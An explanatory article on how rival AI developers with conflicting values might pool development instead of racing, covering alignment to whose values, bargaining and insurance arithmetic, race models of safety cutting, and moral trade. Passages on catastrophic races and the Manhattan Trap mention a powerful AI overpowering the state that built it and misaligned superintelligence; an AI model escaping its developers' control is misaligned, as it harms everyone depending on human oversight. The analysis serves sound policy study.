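# Cooperation and Pooled Development among AI Developers with Incompatible Values

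## What would it mean for AI developers with incompatible values to pool their work?

In pooled development, rival developers of artificial intelligence (AI) combine talent, computing power or decision rights in one project, or bind themselves to share the benefits of AI. The developers may be companies, states or other groups. Researchers in computer science, philosophy and law have discussed such arrangements mostly for very powerful future systems that could let whoever controls them shape the world for a long time.

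Calder and Northgate are two hypothetical AI developers. Calder wants to use the resources of the future to create as many happy minds as possible, most of them digital. Northgate wants people to stay recognisably human, to govern themselves in communities of their own choosing, and to leave most of space alone. Either developer may soon build an AI powerful enough to determine which of these futures happens. They can race, with the winner carrying out its own plan whatever the other thinks, or they can try to negotiate an agreement.

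Two developers have incompatible values if neither can have everything it wants when the other does. There may still be many outcomes that both could live with. Today such differences often stay hidden because health, wealth and autonomy help with almost any goal, so people with very different worldviews agree on pursuing them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this agreement will probably break down as technology improves. Once everyone has plenty of these all-purpose goods, people will turn to what they value for its own sake. Lives designed for the greatest pleasure would then look less and less like lives designed to satisfy people's preferences. The essay concedes that much moral disagreement is really about facts and could shrink with better information, but predicts that a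 good deal will remain.

### Alignment and the choice of whose values to serve

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI do what its principals intend. A principal is a person, company or state on whose behalf an AI acts. The word comes from economics, where a firm's shareholders are the principals of its managers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what you want it to do.

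Much depends on who "you" are. Calder could solve alignment completely and end up with a machine that converts the galaxy into happy digital minds, just as Calder intended. For Northgate, that would remove the danger of a machine that serves nobody, but not the danger of a machine that serves values Northgate rejects. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made much the same distinction in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). He named two ways AI progress could go very badly. People could lose control of the future to AI, or power could become too concentrated, for instance if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else.

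*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that the usual definition of alignment leaves the problem underspecified because it does not settle whose values are the target. A system can perform almost perfectly, in full view of its overseers, and still serve one group of principals at the expense of others, which LaCroix counts as a form of misalignment. Christiano's narrower usage separates whether a system is aligned from whose values it should serve, which is more convenient for thinking about rivals. Calder and Northgate could agree on every technical question about alignment and disagree entirely about whose intentions the machine should carry out.

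Aligning an AI with a single principal, whether a person or a group in close agreement, is already hard. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers what would remain to be solved if researchers managed it. Two nations thinking of deploying one very powerful AI together would still have to decide how far it should follow the principles of each. Critch does not expect anyone to find an ethical principle so compelling that everybody accepts it at once. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, likewise puts less weight on finding the true moral principles than on finding fair ones that people with differing moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. Gabriel also points out that an AI that follows instructions differs from one that follows intentions, preferences, interests or values. Even a single principal has to choose among these, and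 two principals may disagree about which to choose.

Alignment also does not keep AIs with different principals from fighting. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares the situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both the American and Soviet governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so in a broad sense each was aligned with human values. They still came close to causing one because they nearly failed to strike a bargain.

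### The basic concepts

A small example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates most of the formal vocabulary. Alice and Bob have a robot that will soon divide a cake on their behalf. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Alice and Bob are the robot's principals, and the problem is to decide what policy they should give it.

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that also shows what risks a party would accept to get them. If Alice's utility is 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for all of it, and Bob values his own cake in the same way, then Alice is cautious enough to prefer a guaranteed half, worth 20 to her, to a coin toss for the whole cake, worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. If she valued half a cake at 10, she would still prefer more cake to less, but she would take the coin toss.

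A prior is the probabilities a party assigns before it sees new evidence. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being green, and Bob thinks the reverse. Neither cares about the colour. Calder and Northgate might differ in the same way about a more important question, such as whether digital minds can be conscious.

An outcome or policy is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. Always halving the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob, going by his own beliefs, also expects 27. Both prefer this bet to the even split, so the even split is not Pareto-optimal. The result depends on their priors. If both thought the colours equally likely, each would expect only 15 from the bet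 and would prefer the even split.

A Pareto-optimal agreement can still be one-sided. A robot that gives Alice the whole cake, whatever its colour, meets the requirement because any change that helps Bob leaves Alice worse off. Two developers who insist on Pareto-optimality therefore rule out waste, but they still have to settle who gets how much.

The terms developers would accept depend on what would happen without an agreement. With powerful AI, one developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. Whichever gains the advantage ends up with 10,000, and the other falls to 1.

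The disagreement point is what each party expects to get if no agreement is reached. If the two powers in Forethought's example think their chances are equal, each faces an even gamble between 10,000 units and 1. The average is about 5,000, almost exactly what an equal division of the 10,000 would guarantee. Whether the guarantee is worth more than the gamble depends on each side's utility function, as it did with the half cake. For developers negotiating over a shared machine, Critch describes the fallback as separate machines that compete with each other, perhaps in an arms race that leaves less time to make any of them safe. The developers may also disagree about who would win such a race. If Calder puts its own chance at 70% and Northgate puts its own at 60%, at least one of them is overestimating what it can expect without an agreement.

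### Forms of cooperation

Calder and Northgate could cooperate in several ways, which range roughly from shallow to deep depending on how much control over the outcome each developer gives up.

| Form | What the developers share | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Common safety standards | Tests, safety thresholds, reports of incidents | Staff, computing power, AIs, aims and profits |
| Compatible systems | Features that govern how their AIs deal with each other | The AIs, and the aims each one serves |
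| One laboratory, separate versions | Researchers, training resources and a base model | The finished versions and the use of them |
| One joint system | A single AI with a combined objective | The developers' own values and beliefs |
| Treaty on future resources | Claims on what AI brings, whoever builds it | Development, and what each does with its share |

Leading companies now discuss common safety standards more openly than any other form of cooperation. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards while defending competition, arguing in part that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human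 control*, the proposal would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Standards like these could make a race much less dangerous, but they would not resolve the conflict between Calder and Northgate, which could both meet every requirement and still race to decide the future.

Developers can go a step further by building compatible systems, which they develop separately but with agreed features that keep the systems from costly conflict. Torges gives a toy case of why that might be necessary. One AI makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide some territory, and the other is firmly committed to rejecting any division it considers unfair. If the two have different notions of fairness, they can end up at war even though both would have preferred a deal. Developers probably could not write a shared notion of fairness directly into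 present-day AIs, because training leaves such notions implicit in the system's learned behaviour. They could instead agree on training rewards and environments, on instructions for human trainers, or on a procedure for high-stakes negotiations.

Torges also mentions a more ambitious option, in which both AIs pursue a social welfare function (a formula that combines the interests of all parties). Two AIs with this shared goal would differ from a joint system mainly in who owns the hardware. If the AIs are only made compatible, each still works for its own developer, and every set of features will suit one side somewhat better than the other.

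Developers that share standards or make their systems compatible normally stop short of pooled development, since each keeps its own project and whatever that project earns. A single laboratory that releases separate versions does count as pooled development. Its staff train one general-purpose base model, then fine-tune it (train it further to adjust its behaviour) once for Calder and once for Northgate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose this for the United States and China, with a roughly equal split of the computing power that runs the models. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), Altman told OpenAI staff in October 2026 about three possible ends to the AI race, including a merger of the leading laboratories.

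This arrangement gives both developers equally capable AIs while letting each developer keep its own values. Neither falls behind or has to accept an AI that works partly for the other. But the two AIs still have opposed aims and may have to bargain. Their common origin might make them easier to reconcile, though Torges notes that the same training procedure can produce incompatible decision rules because of random differences at the start.

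A joint system would act for both developers. The simplest combined objective is a weighted sum, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are Calder's and Northgate's utility functions and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights are inadequate when the principals have different priors, as the cake bet suggests. Torges tentatively favours a joint system over compatible ones because it avoids bargaining between AIs, as long as every developer takes part, and because the parties would find it harder to back out. The developers must still bargain at the design stage over the trade-offs between their goals or over shares of ownership, and if they cannot agree, they are left with separate systems.

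Unlike the other arrangements in the list, a treaty that divides future resources doesn't require the parties to share engineers or chips. Calder could build its AI alone, win outright, and still owe Northgate half of the resources that followed, which Northgate could use as it liked. Such a treaty requires the least day-to-day cooperation of any arrangement, but it commits the parties on the matter they care about most. They also have to agree to it early. Forethought's two powers have reason to sign while neither knows who would win, but once one has pulled ahead, it has little left to insure against. A more modest treaty could cover only certain kinds of resources, or expire after a set time.

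### Interest, feasibility and right

Whether Calder and Northgate should adopt any of these forms involves three questions, which are easy to run together.

One question is whether pooling is in each developer's interest. Each developer uses its own utility function and beliefs to compare the proposed agreement with its disagreement point, the outcome it expects if no agreement is reached. This is a question of prudence, so even a developer with no concern for anyone else can ask it.

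Another is whether the parties could carry the agreement out. They would need to settle on terms, build a machine that follows them, and stop each other from cheating. A deal that is excellent for both sides when they sign it can still collapse. As Forethought points out, a party that becomes confident it could take most resources for itself has a strong selfish reason to defect, and the usual penalties, such as sanctions and a damaged reputation, are small compared with a decisive strategic advantage.

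Whether pooling would be right is a separate question from whether it would benefit the developers. Forethought's basic case for early deals is that all the parties improve their prospects by their own standards and nobody else is hurt. The second condition is hard to meet when two developers are dividing the future between them. Calder and Northgate might agree on terms that both prefer to a race, and keep to them, while billions of people who were never principals of either AI have no say. They might also bind themselves before they have thought hard enough about what they value. Moral reasons can also favour pooling, even where self-interest does not. A developer that is almost certain to win may gain very little from sharing, but may still wrong everyone else by imposing its own plan.

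## What would rivals gain by pooling instead of racing?

Calder and Northgate could each gain from pooling, even if neither cares about the other. An agreement to share future resources insures both of them against losing everything. Working together, or at an agreed pace, can also make it less likely that AI destroys whatever they are competing for. The value of the insurance depends on a developer's attitude to risk, but almost any developer has reason to want a lower chance of catastrophe.

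### Insurance against losing

In Forethought's example, the winner of the race gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. Winning therefore has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0. At even odds, racing gives each power an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would guarantee each power 5,000 units, fifty times that amount.

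Both powers can prefer pooling even when the odds are uneven. If the United States has a probability p of winning, the race has an expected utility of 4p for it and 4(1 − p) for China. The United States should therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 10⁴ᵖ units, and China any amount above 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. An even split has a utility of log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.7, so the United States prefers it to racing when p is below about 92%. The same limit applies to China's chance of winning, so both prefer an even split when p is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, both would still prefer some uneven split to a race.

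Whatever remains of the 10,000 units after each power has received the least it would accept is the surplus from the deal.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The surplus shrinks slowly at first, then quickly. At 99%, the United States would insist on at least 91% of everything, leaving the two powers little to negotiate over.

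Forethought's case for signing early holds even if one power is already ahead. If both powers reason well from the same evidence, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because it would already have adjusted its estimate, but news will still move them one way or the other. The surplus falls faster as the odds become more lopsided, so a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it.

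Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race today, and that in a year its chance will be either 65% or 95%, with equal probability. The surplus from pooling is now 8,409 units. In a year it will be about 9,577 units if the chance is 65% and 3,688 if it is 95%, which averages about 6,630.

The leader may still be tempted to wait, since a bigger lead would improve its bargaining position. If the two powers always divide the surplus equally, signing today gives the United States about 5,790 units and China 4,210. Waiting gives the United States either 5,190 or 8,150. It values that gamble as much as about 6,500 guaranteed units, so it would rather wait. China would get either 4,810 or 1,850, which it values at about 2,980. Those two values total less than 9,500, and the powers have 10,000 units to share today, so China can offer the United States better terms to sign now.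 With 6,800 units for the United States and 3,200 for China, both do better than they would by waiting.

This argument assumes that both sides would keep the deal once the odds had shifted, which is a serious problem in its own right. It also assumes that they agree about the odds, but with logarithmic utility they could disagree substantially and still reach a deal. If Calder and Northgate put their own chances of winning at 70% and 60%, as before, they would settle for 631 and 251 units, leaving more than 9,000. Only extreme overconfidence would prevent a deal. If each were 95% sure of winning, their minimum demands would total about 12,600 units, which is more than exists.

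The result depends more on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 1,000 units instead of 1, an even gamble would be worth about 3,160 guaranteed units to each side, and an even split would be a much smaller improvement. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival even if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks) gave it enormous economic and conventional military advantages. If he is right, the loser of a race between the United States and China would keep far more than Forethought supposes. His argument does not apply to a race between companies, because they have no nuclear weapons.

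### Parties that do not need insurance

The insurance gain vanishes for a party whose utility is linear in resources, so that each extra unit is worth as much to it as the last. Calder may well be like this, since the thousandth galaxy can hold as many happy minds as the first. At even odds, it would narrowly prefer the race, which gives it an expected 5,000.5 units, to an even split, which gives it 5,000. If Northgate's utility is linear too, their minimum demands add up to 10,001 units whatever the odds, so no division of 10,000 units can satisfy both. Overconfidence also matters much more between such parties. If they put their own chances of winning at 70% and 60%, they would together demand about 13,000 units.

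Calder could still profit by insuring a more cautious rival. If Northgate has logarithmic utility and the odds are even, Northgate would accept anything above 100 units, while Calder needs slightly more than 5,000. A deal that gives Calder 7,000 and Northgate 3,000 suits both. Calder doesn't value the certainty itself, but it gains because Northgate gives up part of its expected share to avoid risk, much as a customer pays an insurer a premium. Forethought describes similar deals between individuals, in which someone who does not mind risk insures someone who does.

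### Does abundance weaken the motive to grab?

So far the total has stayed fixed at 10,000 units. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the prospect of a vastly larger total changes what rivals want to do. When two parties divide a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only what the other loses. If AI multiplied the stock by 1,000, a party that started with half could become 1,000 times richer by keeping a half share, or 1,800 times richer by taking 90%. Drexler thinks that to the party today, this difference looks small compared with the difference between sharing in the growth and missing it. A bid for the larger share would also invite opposition and perhaps a destructive war.

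Logarithmic utility does not support the first part of this argument. If the total is T, the difference in utility between having 90% of it and having 50% is log₁₀(0.9T) − log₁₀(0.5T) = log₁₀(1.8), or about 0.26. This doesn't depend on T, so the extra share is worth as much after a thousandfold expansion as before it. But growth does change how much a party should be willing to risk for that share.

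Suppose two parties start with 0.5 units each. A party can accept half of the enlarged total, or it can bid for 90% and stay at 0.5 units if it fails. With a probability q of success, it prefers the bid only if

q × log(0.9T) + (1 − q) × log(0.5) > log(0.5T),

which simplifies to q > log T / log 1.8T. The table shows the lowest chance of success that would justify a bid, with linear utility for comparison.

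| Growth of the total | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 29% |
| 10 times | 80% | 53% |
| 100 times | 89% | 55% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 56% |

A party with logarithmic utility should therefore become much more cautious as the total grows, and most of the change comes with the first tenfold increase. A party with linear utility would also want better odds than before, but it would still gamble at any odds noticeably better than even.

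These figures hold only if a failed bid shuts the party out of the growth. If a failed bid instead left it with 10% of the enlarged total, a party with logarithmic utility would need a 73% chance of success to prefer fighting, whether the total had grown 1.5 times or 1,000 times. The size of the growth would then have no effect on its willingness to fight. The prospect of a large, peaceful share restrains a party only if it could lose most of that share by fighting.

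Drexler acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote. Most people would be far more eager to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, although a logarithmic function treats the two steps as equal. Drexler's argument therefore needs parties whose wants level off faster than a logarithm does. If a party's utility from r units is −1/r, for example, the difference in utility between a 50% share and a 90% share becomes a thousand times smaller when the total becomes a thousand times larger. Northgate may be such a party, if its self-governing communities need only a limited amount, but Calder's demand for more minds has no natural limit. Drexler also grants that a desire for power over others remains a problem however rich everyone becomes.

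### What rivals lose together

Even two linear developers have a common interest if their race could end in a disaster that leaves neither with anything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, thinks this interest outweighs their conflict, because the difference between a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) aligned with one group's values and one aligned with another's "pales" beside the difference between either and a misaligned one. If alignment is as hard as it looks, different groups of developers already have strong reasons to collaborate. MIRI quotes Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who objects to describing AI as a winner-takes-all prize because this makes groups want to enter the race. He would rather describe it as a reckless pursuit that would quite likely kill the people who succeed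 in it.

The claim is plausible for developers who would all leave people alive, free and prosperous, and who disagree mainly about what to do with the rest of space. It is less obvious for Calder and Northgate, because Northgate might consider a galaxy of pleasure-filled digital minds nearly as bad as an empty one. A developer that expected its rival's future to contain enormous suffering might even prefer extinction. Developers also differ, as MIRI notes, in how difficult they think alignment is. One that expects it to be easy will see little reason to slow down.

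*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents this kind of disagreement as a number. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The teams' "enmity", e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In this model, MIRI's claim would mean that e is close to 0.

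Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better for it than watching a rival win by s − s(1 − e) = se, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

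s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

Every team chooses complete safety if μ, which measures how much skill counts relative to risk-taking, is at least en, the level of enmity multiplied by the number of teams. In the formula, more teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely. A larger μ makes it less likely because a team gains less by taking risks.

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, a team of capability c chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), or complete safety once that ratio reaches 1, so the weakest teams cut safety the most. If every team knows every capability, only the two most capable matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the runner-up. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let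 the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that much safety without provoking a challenge. The narrower its advantage, the less safety it can choose.

With μ = 1, the model's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
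| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues find the effect of information surprising. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Whether they are safer knowing only their own capability or knowing every team's depends on how much skill matters (μ) and on the enmity between them. Adding teams increases the danger, with one exception. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

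Low enmity does not guarantee a safe race either. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of only 0.1, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any capability, even its own, and about 10% if all capabilities are public, but 39% if each team knows only its own. In that last case, the teams' scores are so close together that a team can overtake many possible rivals by cutting safety very slightly. So even if MIRI is right about what is at stake, racing developers could still cause a disaster that all of them regard as far worse than a rival's victory.

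Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. Pooled development can lower both the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e), which are the two factors people could most easily influence. A merger reduces n, and a project that serves both partners reduces e because neither has to fear the other's success. If everybody joins one project, it has no rivals and can choose complete safety. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information, each has a one-half chance of winning and then a one-half chance of success, so each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If they instead built one safe AI and tossed a coin to decide whose values it would serve, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5.

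### A gain that even linear parties share

An invented example shows how this gain differs from insurance. Suppose that Calder and Northgate both have linear utility, so neither minds risk. There are 10,000 units at stake, and the loser of a race gets nothing. A race has a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and a joint project has a 10% chance. If the two are equally likely to win, racing gives each an expected 0.7 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 3,500 units. Equal shares in the joint project give each 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500. Both gain because safer development raises their expected total by 2,000 units.

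Now suppose that Calder would win 90% of the races that did not end in catastrophe. Racing is worth 6,300 units to Calder and 700 to Northgate. The joint project is still worth 9,000, so the surplus is still 2,000. If Calder receives 75% of whatever the project yields, it expects 6,750 units and Northgate expects 2,250. Unlike the insurance surplus, this surplus can remain when one side is ahead, but it shrinks if a long lead makes the race safer, as it does in the race model when capabilities are public.

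The gain from pooling depends entirely on how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe compared with racing. Two developers who combined their chips and staff might reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Unless they used the absence of a rival to be more careful, their joint project could be as risky as the race, and linear parties would then gain nothing from it.

### Doubts about the race model

Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple and mention that it could be extended to include uncertain information, different levels of enmity between teams, or teams that react to each other over time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another simplification, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. A developer that expected to survive its own accidents better than its rivals would have less reason to be careful and less to gain from a joint project.

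The model also assumes that safety slows a team down. In a forum discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, one commenter objected that developers may need some safety just to make an AI that works in the real world. That is surely true of some precautions, since nobody can sell a system that ignores its instructions, but the assumption holds as long as other precautions slow a team down. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that commercial rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between states would probably divert resources from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

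The warning about information has held up less well. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that revealing rivals' capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but gives them more reason to take risks if they discover they are close. The effect of enmity may also vary more than the formula suggests. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind will not use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

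A more basic limitation of the 2013 model is that each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot slow down, watch what its rival does and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can. Each firm keeps scaling up its technology until it stops for good, and further scaling by the more advanced firm risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the danger is high compared with the profit from scaling, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If both are known to be rational and each sees at once when the other stops, neither scales beyond a definite point. But if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may keep scaling until there is a disaster, which is then certain to happen eventually.

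Information therefore makes restraint possible in this model but increases risk in the older one, because the two models concern different kinds of information. Learning how strong a rival is can tempt a developer to cut safety and overtake it, while a developer that learns its rival has stopped no longer needs to keep going. Members of a joint project would have both kinds of information, and much less reason to exploit what they know about each other's strength. Fudenberg and Koh add that transparency can backfire when firms only half trust each other, because each may prefer to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

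### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that shared danger does not change this. If a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, whoever caused it, each side counts the same harm whether it races or holds back. The harm therefore cancels out of the comparison, and both sides race however large the catastrophe is.

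Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. They conclude that racing defeats its own purpose. A rival that expected such an advantage might attack before the project was finished. An AI able to overpower great powers could also overpower the state that built it if that state lost control, and even a controlled AI could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. States would therefore prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected the other side to, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model, partly because they think racing makes opponents more likely to race.

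The disagreement is about whether one side's restraint would lower the total risk. If the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at almost the same time, holding back achieves little and the catastrophe cancels out of the decision. If restraint gives researchers more time, or leads the rival to slow down too, the catastrophe does not cancel out. On either view, both sides would be better off if they could rely on each other to hold back. The size of the catastrophe counts fully towards the value of an agreement, because an agreement changes the behaviour of both sides, while the cancellation argument applies only to one racer deciding alone.

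Rivals might slow down without any agreement under some conditions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The paper compares two patterns, racing and pacing. Only racing is stable when the danger is slight, while severe danger makes pacing the only stable pattern because each firm holds back to protect its own future profits. In between, either can persist, and developers who fear a race could get one because they expect it. An agreement would be most useful in this middle range, where it could lead developers to expect pacing instead. The paper also finds that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. A joint laboratory would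 leave its members less room to do that.

### How large could the safety gain be?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the difference between racing and keeping a common pace. In Gan's model, three laboratories decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, during the period between an AI that automates programming for machine learning and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories are risk-neutral, so none of the gain from a common pace comes from insurance against losing. In a race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%. After discounting for the delay at Gan's rate, each laboratory's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the rule as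 in the race.

Laboratories race for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because its rivals bear the rest. Speed also improves its chance of winning a prize that some laboratory will win anyway. Gan finds that a common safety requirement reduces the risk much less than a coordinated pace does. If every laboratory had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall only to about 54%, because the laboratories would respond by racing faster. If they all instantly published everything they learned about making AI more capable, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead.

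These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the importance of arriving first so that racing laboratories choose that speed. The chance of catastrophe in a race falls to 53% with two laboratories instead of three, but this does not show what would happen if two of the three merged and combined their chips, because each laboratory in the model has the same computing power however many rivals it faces.

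Experimental evidence is thinner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game in which a safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, or that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. This fits the idea that people take risks because they are afraid of losing to a rival, a fear that pooling could remove. However, the setbacks harmed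 only the player who risked them, so the game did not test how people behave when one racer can ruin everyone.

Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that a slower pace would be safer. She argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals have built or intend to do. A faster and more open race might shorten that period and reduce the risk of miscalculation. Her argument is strongest against an agreement to slow down that leaves each side guessing about the other's progress. It is weaker against a joint laboratory, where Calder's engineers would work beside Northgate's and could see how far the project had come.

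## Which conflicts of value leave room for a deal?

Insurance and safer development could benefit many pairs of rivals, whatever each plans to do with its share. Some rivals could gain more by trading things they care little about for things they care a lot about. Whether they can depends on how their values conflict.

Two parties may want the same resources for different uses, as when two religions want to build temples on the same hill. They may care most about different things, so that each can give up what it values little. Or one may want what the other most wants to prevent. Real conflicts often mix all three. Calder and Northgate both have plans for the Milky Way, but Northgate cares about it much more. Northgate also wants most of space to stay empty, while Calder wants to fill it.

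### Parties with different priorities

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants farm animals to suffer less. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and that Victoria will start giving 1% of her income to the poor. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for a cause he cares about in exchange for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost. Ord calls this moral trade, which is trade made possible by the parties' different moral views and does not require either to persuade the other.

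Pelc (2025), in *Who’s Afraid of Moral Trade?*, distinguishes moral trade from ordinary trade. Someone who likes blueberries benefits when other people prefer raspberries, but Victoria would rather Paul shared her view of animals, and trade is her second choice.

Calder and Northgate could trade in this way over space. Suppose each divides 100 points between the Milky Way and all the other reachable galaxies, by how much it cares about controlling each, and that half of a region is worth half its points. Calder values only minds, so it gives the Milky Way, one galaxy among a great many, 1 point and the others 99. Northgate wants the Milky Way for human communities and the other galaxies kept empty, and it gives the Milky Way 80 points and the others 20.

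| Developer | Points for the Milky Way | Points for other galaxies | Before: half of each region | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder | 1 | 99 | 50 | 99 |
| Northgate | 80 | 20 | 50 | 80 |

Northgate gives up its half of the other galaxies, which is worth 10 points to it, and receives Calder's half of the Milky Way, which is worth 40. Calder loses half a point and gains 49.5. Neither developer minds risk in this example, and a race at even odds would be worth 50 points to each, the same as an even split, so the gain comes entirely from their different priorities and not from insurance against losing the race. If Northgate had also given the Milky Way 1 point and the rest 99, any swap that helped one developer would have hurt the other.

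A less extreme difference would still leave room for a deal. If Northgate gave the Milky Way only 40 points, the full exchange would leave it worse off than an even split would. But if it also kept a sixth of the other galaxies empty, it would have 50 points again, and Calder would still have 82.5. Slightly better terms for Northgate would then leave both better off than an even split.

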